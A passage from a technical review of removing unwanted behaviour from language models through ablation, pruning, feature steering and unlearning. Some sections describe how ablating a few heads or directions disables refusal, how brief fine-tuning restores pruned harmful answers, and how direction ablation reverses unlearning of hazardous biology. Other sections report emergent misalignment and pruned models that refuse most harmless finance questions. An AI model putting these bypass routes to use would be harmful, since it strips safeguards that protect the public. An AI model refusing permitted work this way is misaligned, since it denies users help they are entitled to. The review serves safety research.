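| --- | --- | --- |
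| L11H2 | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| L11H9 | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| L10H10 | −0.018 | 0.02 or less in size |
| L10H6 | −0.012 (may be zero) | +0.10 |
| L10H1 | −0.004 (may be zero) | 0.02 or less in size |

The two studies intervened differently, so their numbers need not match, but in both, L11H2 and L10H2 respond most to the loss of the name movers. L10H2 behaves like a backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 goes from −0.36 to 0.24, so it opposes the right name in the intact model and supports it after the loss. L10H10 and L10H1 barely respond, even though Wang and colleagues listed both as backups.

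The two accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to. They would disagree about a component that doesn't respond to small reductions in the core's signal but switches on after larger ones. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out such a component, but their best candidate, L11H10, had another explanation. Of the ten heads in the indirect-object circuit that their intervention could reach, seven followed the law, two barely responded, and L11H10 had a curved response. L11H10 was reacting largely to L10H7, the copy-suppression head, which was responding to the name movers. Dosing L10H7 together with the name movers made the curve nearly straight.

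### Extending the set of ablated components

After ablating some components, a developer should measure the remaining ones again before choosing what to ablate next, because their roles may have changed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 lowered the margin by 1.25 logits in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 after they ablated the name movers. If naming Mary were the unwanted behaviour, L10H7 would be worth keeping at first and worth ablating once the name movers had been ablated.

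The co-ablation score isn't enough to make that choice, because it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. A high-scoring head might now counteract the unwanted behaviour more strongly. The developer therefore has to check whether ablating the head makes the behaviour less likely, add it to the set if so, and repeat the search with the larger set. The developer can reuse the measurements from the intact model, so each new round needs only about one run over the test prompts per remaining head.

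Ablating more components doesn't always remove more of the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the correct name's margin over the wrong one by 4.75 logits when they ablated the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. With only the circuit ablated, the other 118 heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too restored some of the margin.

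Finding the backups is also not necessarily the most effective way to stop a behaviour. After Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and all eight known backups, GPT-2 small was still right on 71% of the sentences. When they ablated the name movers and, instead of the backups, eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model, accuracy fell to 18%. These eight heads tended to be in earlier layers. But ablating them also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as ablating the backups did, which counts against premise 4 of the removal argument, that the model can spare what the developer ablates.

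Repeated co-ablation can also stop too early. If two further backups can each replace S on their own, ablating just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. The developer would have to ablate both together to find them, as in the search for a cut set. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that is impractical in current models.

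The developer's final set of heads has been tested only on the prompts used to find it. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from tasks in which the model chooses between two names, judges statements true or false, or continues repeated sequences. Insults and dangerous instructions can take many forms, so a search that finds every head behind one form could miss the heads behind another.

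## Removing dispositions: toxicity, harmful compliance and emergent misalignment

In 2023, Li, Davies and Nadeau tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text, a behaviour that takes far more forms than choosing between two names. They ablated connections instead of whole components. Ablating the connection from one head to another removes the first head's output from the second head's input, while every other component still receives it. Researchers can therefore block one use of a head without losing the others.

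They could not test every combination of 11,611 connections, so they searched by training. They gave each connection a number w between 0 and 1, and the component at the receiving end got

w × (normal signal) + (1 − w) × (substitute)

The substitute was zero in one version and the sender's average output in another. Every w started at 1, which leaves the model intact. Training then adjusted these numbers to minimise

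(loss on ordinary text) − α × (loss on toxic text) + λ × (penalty for ablating connections)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. A larger α puts more emphasis on making toxic text hard to predict, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on ablating few connections. Because λ increased during training, the search tended to find a set of ablations that worked and then drop the unnecessary ones. At the end, the researchers rounded every w to 0 or 1.

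Adjusting many connections together can reveal combinations that single ablations miss. An idle backup route gives the search no signal at first, but it starts to affect the model's behaviour once the usual route has weakened.

The table compares the results with those from fine-tuning, which used the same two losses but could change all the model's weights. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and the worst prompts are those on which the original model scored above 0.9.

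| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections set to their average | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the toxicity, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text that followed something toxic. The loss on that text rose by 2.8, which means the model typically gave each correct token about a sixteenth of its earlier probability. Ablation avoided this damage. Li, Davies and Nadeau argue that a model can memorise the bad examples when training adjusts millions of weights, but not when it only sets the few on-off switches used in ablation.

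So premise 4 of the removal argument, that the model can spare whatever else the ablated parts do, held up well, at least for predicting text. Premise 1, that the ablation stops the behaviour in tests, was only partly true. A toxicity score of 0.567 is still fairly high, so some routes to toxic text must avoid the 12 connections. Although the ablated models' writing was less toxic, they could predict toxic text about as well as before. Their loss on it was 4.954 before ablation, 5.027 with 12 ablations and 4.895 with 84.

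The same method did better on a much simpler target. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, ablating 400 of about 38,000 connections lowered accuracy on one digit from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

### Choosing individual weights

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues worked with much smaller units, pruning individual weights that help chat models carry out harmful requests. Their main tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion.

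They first collected harmful answers from copies of the models that could no longer refuse. For each weight W, they then calculated

score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the harmful answer, and ∂L/∂W is how fast L changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus the score. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so deleting the weight should raise L by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative average scores are therefore the candidates for pruning.

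Some of these weights also matter for harmless tasks, so Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and removed the highest-scoring weights from the candidates. In the Llama model, this left the weights that were in the top 0.004% for harmful answers but not in the top 0.07% for ordinary ones.

About 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters remained, which is still 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

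The scores come from gradients in the intact model, so they can miss a backup component that becomes active only when others are removed. Selecting components by these scores therefore can't guarantee premise 3, that no other component will produce the behaviour. Only tests of the pruned model can support that premise.

### The harmful answers that remain

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on new requests, using several kinds of input meant to elicit harmful answers. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how willing, specific and relevant it was, so not refusing was not enough for a high score.

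Pruning reduced many scores almost to zero. With one set of inputs, the intact models averaged between 0.15 and 0.34, and the pruned models averaged 0.002 or less. But in the strongest test, in which the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned Llama model still scored 0.35, the smaller Qwen model 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. The intact Llama model scored 0.67 on this test, so pruning removed only about half of the behaviour in Llama.

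On another set of inputs, Llama scored 0.24 after pruning, down from 0.43, and at one setting the pruned model scored slightly higher than the intact one. Both pruned Qwen models scored about 0.02 or less on the same inputs. Premise 2, that the ablation also works on untested inputs, therefore held for many kinds of input but failed for some. Orgad and colleagues chose how much to prune to show that harmful answers could be separated from useful abilities, not to remove as many harmful answers as possible. Heavier pruning might have removed more of them, but it would probably have done more damage to useful abilities.

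The evidence for Premise 2 is stronger across topics. The researchers chose which weights to prune using only one type of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after excluding requests that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair of types. The weights chosen for different types of harm also overlapped much more with each other than with the weights used to answer trivia questions.

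Two controls tested whether it mattered which weights were pruned. Deleting random weights of similar size, with the same number from each part of the model, changed almost nothing. This is a weak control, because losing a few random weights has little effect on a large model. The stronger control kept the chosen weights and pruned the ones ranked just below them instead. Harmful answers still fell, but by less than in the main pruning, especially in the harder tests and the larger models. The weights below the cut-off therefore also support the behaviour, and the main pruning leaves them in place.

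### What the model loses

The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the models became too cautious.

Standard benchmarks missed much of this caution. When Orgad and colleagues asked harmless questions about personal finance, a topic close to some that models learn to refuse, the Llama model refused 70% of them after pruning, up from 2% before. The smaller Qwen model began 73% of its responses with an apology, and the larger one 46%, but both nearly always went on to answer. Premise 4 therefore failed badly for Llama on this topic.

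The models also began to refuse useful requests about harm. The smaller Qwen model refused 99% of the time when asked only to explain why a request was harmful, up from 1% before. When the researchers got around these refusals, its explanations were still fairly good, scoring 3.9 out of 5 compared with 5.0 in the intact model. Llama's score fell from 4.6 to 4.2. The models could therefore still explain harm much better than their refusals suggested, but a company could not use them to moderate content without first fixing the refusals.

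This excess caution does not fully explain the loss of harmful answers. When the researchers disabled refusal, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text, whereas the harmful answers should have returned in full if pruning had only made the models refuse more. When the researchers instead pruned weights that support refusal, the models refused less but could still produce harmful answers. These results form a double dissociation, and the two sets of weights hardly overlap. The dissociation is fairly convincing because the test with refusal disabled rules out the simplest alternative, a single balance between refusing and complying.

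### Why harmful answers could be separated

Pruning cannot remove every ability this selectively. When Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual knowledge, the ability to produce harmful answers declined roughly in step with accuracy on trivia in all three models. Success in removing harmful answers is therefore no reason to expect success with another behaviour.

Safety training seems to make harmful answers easier to remove. In Llama before chat and safety training, the researchers could reduce harmful answers by up to 57% without losing more than 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy. After that training, they could reduce them by up to 95% within the same limit. They also tested successive versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training.

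| Version of OLMo | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After initial training on text | 47.1% | Not tested |
| After further training on selected text | 54.7% | Not tested |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After training to prefer better answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

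With refusal disabled, pruning improved most after the model was trained to prefer one answer over another. Earlier fine-tuning on example answers had mostly made it easier for pruning to trigger refusals. Orgad and colleagues think safety training gradually makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights. They acknowledge that the training stages differ in other ways and that isolating the cause would require a controlled experiment. Model size also matters, as they could not separate harmful answers from useful abilities in the smallest Qwen model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

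If they are right, pruning works best on behaviour that training has already discouraged. That would fit the partial result in GPT-2, which had no safety training, although the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

### Whether harmful answers return

The pruned weights do not form a single bottleneck. In the smaller Qwen model, pruning only the chosen weights in the first half of the layers left a score of 0.70 on the strongest test, and pruning only those in the second half left 0.63. The intact model had scored 0.64 on a similar set of requests, so pruning either half alone had little effect. Pruning both left 0.13. We would expect this pattern if either half of the model could sustain the behaviour without the other, as with an OR gate. In Llama, however, pruning the first half alone achieved most of the effect.

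Further training might then need to repair only one of the two halves. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, and the harmful answers largely returned. The recovery was incomplete, because more of the answers had the form of a harmful answer but contained nothing usable. Premise 3 still fails if other people can train the model. The models had kept the knowledge behind the answers, so pruning had made the capability harder to draw out but had not removed it.

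Ordinary training is a fairer test for a model that only its developer can change. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, the pruned models scored 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 on harmful requests, from smallest to largest. Intact models with the same training scored 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22. Pruning still protected the two smaller models fairly well, but the largest scored about two-thirds as high as its intact counterpart.

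### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also make it behave badly in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by pruning models before fine-tuning them. They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They used this copy's answers to further prompts to score the weights, pruned the original model, and gave it the same fine-tuning. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training topic as well as unpruned ones did, but they behaved badly on other topics much less often.

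This is an unusually direct test of premise 3, because the pruned model went through the training that normally produces the behaviour. In most cases, pruning weights chosen using one topic also helped when the fine-tuning used another. Pruning the weights behind harmful compliance helped only occasionally, so a developer would have to treat the two problems separately. Pruning sometimes had side effects, such as a significant loss of coding ability in the smaller Qwen model after pruning based on the sports advice.

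Advice on different topics may depend on the same weights because it comes from the same imitated character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during their initial training, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen the whole character.

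To look for these characters, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

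Subtracting a feature is not quite ablation, because it can push the model past the point where the feature is absent. The strongest feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. No single feature's effects matched the mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model. A developer who removed only the strongest feature could therefore leave some of the misbehaviour in place.

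Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared their effects with those of random directions. Because the directions existed before this fine-tuning, the paper treats them as a cause of the misalignment, not just a description of models that already have it.

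### One direction or several?

If every case of emergent misalignment used the same direction, a developer could find it once and remove it from every model fine-tuned from the same original model. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad advice had very similar misalignment directions. Most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

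Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity between directions from different training sets depends on the format of the examples. In one OLMo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, while ablating that model's own direction reduced it.

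Orgad and colleagues showed that pruning transfers between medical, financial and sports advice, which all have a similar format. They did not test insecure code, which limits what we can conclude from the pruning results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for shared attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using the same three topics, so the same limit applies.

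The researchers ranked 368 heads in each fine-tuned model by how strongly they pushed the original model towards that fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three topics. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

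| Fine-tuning topic | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads clearly matter, but replacing them left between a quarter and almost three-fifths of the misaligned answers. Fine-tuning had also changed the MLP layers and all the other heads, which may have produced the remaining misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir tested only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

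Small sets of prompts are a particular problem for premise 2 here. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. A developer who tested only distant prompts could therefore conclude that an ablation had worked when those prompts had produced little misbehaviour before it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates also shift substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers.

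Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data is also a simple alternative to ablation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The repair may not last, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly rapid recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and aligned again.

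### Heads that suppress refusal

Another way to stop harmful answers is to ablate whatever prevents a model from refusing. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse. In several models with poor safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer.

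They traced the drop to a few attention heads, mostly in later layers, whose output pushed the classifier's prediction away from refusal. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%.

These heads suppress refusal, so ablating them leaves the components that produce harmful answers intact. The model had kept its ability to refuse, and refusal returned once the suppression stopped, as orienting did in Sprague's cats. The result lasts only while refusal remains strong, and premise 3 would fail if later training weakened refusal. Other heads might also take over the suppression, as one copy-suppression head in GPT-2 partly does when another is ablated.

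Yin and colleagues say that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve. A head may also serve several purposes at once, which threatens premise 4, and they avoided ablating 10% of the heads when generating answers because the text might have collapsed. They prefer light fine-tuning, and trained two models on the 700 training examples where the predicted chance of refusal dropped most. The models had given harmful answers to 19–38% of requests before this training, and gave them to 3–6% afterwards. Their accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by at most one percentage point.

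### Refusal that survives ablation

Safety behaviour can also depend on a few components, so ablation can remove a safeguard as easily as a fault. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore trained models to refuse through several internal routes. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks.

Their method repeats three steps. The first finds a direction in the residual stream that the model needs in order to refuse. The second ablates this direction along with all those found in earlier rounds, by replacing each residual-stream vector h with

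h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the directions found so far. The third step fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while these directions are missing. To preserve its other behaviour, the training also keeps its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model, with nothing ablated.

After ten rounds on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Coalson and Hong ablated all ten directions together, and the share of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round ablated only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. Ablating that version's ten directions raised harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Several of these directions could trigger refusal when added to the model, but they did not compensate for one another when ablated. A behaviour can therefore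 have many contributing directions and still be easy to remove.

The added routes also helped against inputs meant to bring out harmful answers. Across five models and six kinds of input, the trained models gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods. The trained models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average. However, one model gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests for one kind of input.

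This shows directly how premise 3 can fail. In each round, the researchers ablated what refusal depended on, then trained the model to refuse without it, and the model learned to refuse in a different way. A developer could accidentally restore an unwanted behaviour like this if training after an ablation still rewards it. The replacement mechanism may also be harder to find. The last five of the ten directions were hardly active on harmful requests, and the model still refused with all ten ablated. Coalson and Hong suspect that it had begun to refuse by means that a search for single directions can't detect.

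## Removing capabilities: unlearning, relearning and training for removal

After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought most of those answers back. A developer who keeps the model's weights private might accept that, but the removal has failed if the aim was to make the model unable to help design a pathogen. A disposition only has to become rare, whereas a capability has to stay absent under any prompt and, if the weights are public, after retraining.

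Capabilities are also hard to separate from one another. The pruning that separated harmful answers from useful abilities could not do the same for factual knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons.

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Most unlearning methods use fine-tuning rather than ablation. They train the model to do badly on the unwanted material, while training on other material to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Gradient difference, for example, trains the model to predict unwanted texts badly and other texts well. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations in a few layers when the unwanted subject comes up. As with ablation, it is hard to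 tell whether the capability has gone or has only stopped showing.

### What fast relearning proves

In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain an altered model and measure how fast the removed behaviour returns. A fast return suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and had only become inaccessible. But the model may instead have learned the capability afresh during retraining, as brains sometimes do after a lesion.

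Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether models recover from a very large ablation. They fine-tuned small models to find names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked the neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, this lowered the score for finding names of all kinds from 0.937 to 0.034 out of 1. After two more passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. Earlier layers now responded more strongly to place names, and the neurons that took over from the removed ones had often responded to similar words before the ablation.

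This counts against premise 3 of the removal argument, that no other part will supply the behaviour, since the model regained the ability even after losing half the neurons. But it doesn't show that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning. The retraining texts had the names labelled, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes, so the model may have learned the task again about as fast as it did the first time.

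Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely rules out new learning as the reason a model recovers unlearned facts. They apply unlearning to a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the model does much better than chance, the knowledge must have remained in its weights after unlearning, because the retraining did not include the tested facts.

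By their definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the weights would have turned out the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Complete removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. Since nobody can calculate this for a large model, Deeb and Roger use a rougher measure:

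recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after retraining)

They retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate (accuracy after retraining as a share of the original accuracy) was at least 88% after each of three unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU. Most of the knowledge had clearly survived, though the rate somewhat overstates how much came back, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 80%, guessing among four answers would give a recovery rate of 31%.

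Two controls support the test. In the first, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the others. In the second, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was still in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining raised it to 83%.

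Birthdays that a model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because practising one part of the skill teaches the rest. For a skill, it is better to compare the altered model with one that never had the skill. If the altered model learns it faster, some of the skill probably survived.

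Most later results agree that unlearning leaves much of the targeted capability in the model. According to a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which are very unlikely to have taught it anything hazardous, restored most of its hazardous capabilities. The survey also reports that ablating certain directions in the residual stream reversed unlearning without changing any weights, raising accuracy on questions about hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The unlearning seems to have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

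*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood deliberate attempts to reverse them by fine-tuning. However, a developer who controls the model can reapply the unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning and regain some of the effect.

Some newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on models that had forgotten equally much, and found that less knowledge returned with its method. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the material they had unlearned and compared them with a model that had never trained on any of it. One version stayed close to that model throughout the retraining. So unlearning after training can sometimes withstand a brief relearning test, although a longer one might reveal a difference.

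### Finding where a fact is stored

Unlearning might last longer if it changed the weights that hold the knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They located facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a method called causal tracing.

In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers and calculate

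tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(original) − p(noised)]

If restoring those layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Next, they rewrote the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. Edits generally worked no better in layers with large tracing effects, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Across 652 facts, the correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was not much more useful when the aim was to erase a fact.

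Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. This is enough to correct a mistake, but it is a problem for removal because the original fact may still be in the weights.

Causal tracing might be bad at finding where models store facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on facts about invented authors, but let training change only a random 10% of the vectors that the MLPs add to the residual stream. They then applied four unlearning methods, changing either those vectors or a random set of the same size elsewhere. The two choices gave about the same balance between forgetting the facts and keeping other knowledge, with no statistically significant differences.

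So even knowing exactly where the facts were stored did not help these methods, although it would have allowed complete removal. Training on the facts had changed only the chosen vectors, so resetting them to their earlier values would have restored the original model exactly. Fine-tuning doesn't restore those values, because many different changes to the weights can suppress the same answers.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, found more benefit from knowing where the information was stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to three groups and checked whether the methods changed the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best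 ordinary method scored 0.515 on this check, where 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. It stopped the model from giving the addresses, almost entirely by changing other weights.

They also tested a method that could change only the weights holding the unwanted details. To see whether the details would return, they fine-tuned every model on other people's details and then asked for the removed ones 200 times. Fewer email addresses came back with this method than with any other, but for phone numbers and driver's licences it generally did no better than the best ordinary method.

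The two studies may disagree because Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured only what the models had forgotten and kept, while Boglioni and colleagues also retrained them. Location could matter little for stopping an answer but more for keeping it from returning. The method in *LACUNA* also used a different training objective from the methods it outperformed, so location may not fully explain its success.

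Removal may also work better if researchers first identify what each component does with a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, then picked the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly.

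In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they edited the lookup layers and, for comparison, other sets of components, including those chosen by causal tracing. They then retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Fewer facts returned after edits to the lookup layers than after the other edits, and the models were also less likely to give the old answers to multiple-choice questions. One likely reason is that tracing tends to select components near the output, and editing those leaves the fact in the residual stream, where the model can still use it through another route.

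Direct ablation has had some success too. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified individual vectors in MLP layers that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but ablating them removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Locating knowledge after training can therefore sometimes work, but this result doesn't show how much knowledge of the same subject is stored elsewhere in the model.

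### Choosing the location before training

A developer can avoid much of this search by deciding before training which components will learn the unwanted subject. Ordinary training works backwards from the model's errors to calculate a gradient for every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Any text can change almost any weight, so knowledge of virology can end up throughout the model.

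*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control this by blocking some gradients, depending on the text. In the simplest case, the change to a weight w is

change in w = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size, ∂L/∂w is the gradient, and m is 1 if the text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. Suppose one weight is in a part reserved for virology and another is in the rest of the model. Both have a gradient of −0.2, and η is 0.1. An ordinary text would increase both by 0.02. With routing, a virology text increases only the reserved weight.

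The original method blocks gradients as they pass backwards through the activations, which also alters the gradients of earlier weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculate all the gradients normally and then discard the ones they don't want to use. This does less damage to the rest of the training and lets less of the unwanted subject into the other weights. Their method works as follows:

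1. Before training, reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject.
2. On texts labelled as unwanted, run the whole model but update only the reserved parts.
3. On texts labelled as safe, set the reserved parts to zero and update the rest.
4. On unlabelled texts, train the whole model normally.
5. After training, set the reserved parts to zero permanently.

The last step is zero ablation, but the zeros should disrupt later layers less than usual because the third step has trained the model to work with them.

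Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons, few enough to count as "a few components". The method slightly reduced general performance, by about as much as training with 5% less computing power would have.

They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had unlearned biology through RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

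| How biology was removed | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved parts ablated | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models provide the comparison missing from the DistilBERT experiment. RMU must have left a lot of knowledge behind, because the RMU model recovered about seven times as fast as a model that had seen hardly any biology. The model with ablated parts had no such advantage.

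The ablated model's slightly worse general performance could also have slowed its recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models from earlier points in their training, when their general performance matched the ablated model's. In the later stages of retraining, the ablated model recovered at about the same rate as the one with the weak filter. The ablation therefore seems about as good as leaving out the biology articles, but not clearly better.

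### Leaving the data out

If filtering works as well, a developer might prefer to leave the unwanted texts out of training, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does. Shilov and colleagues report that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning after training does. But the unwanted texts are hard to identify. The classifier for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data, much of it harmless. A less cautious filter would miss more of the hazardous texts, and training on them could change any weight in the model.

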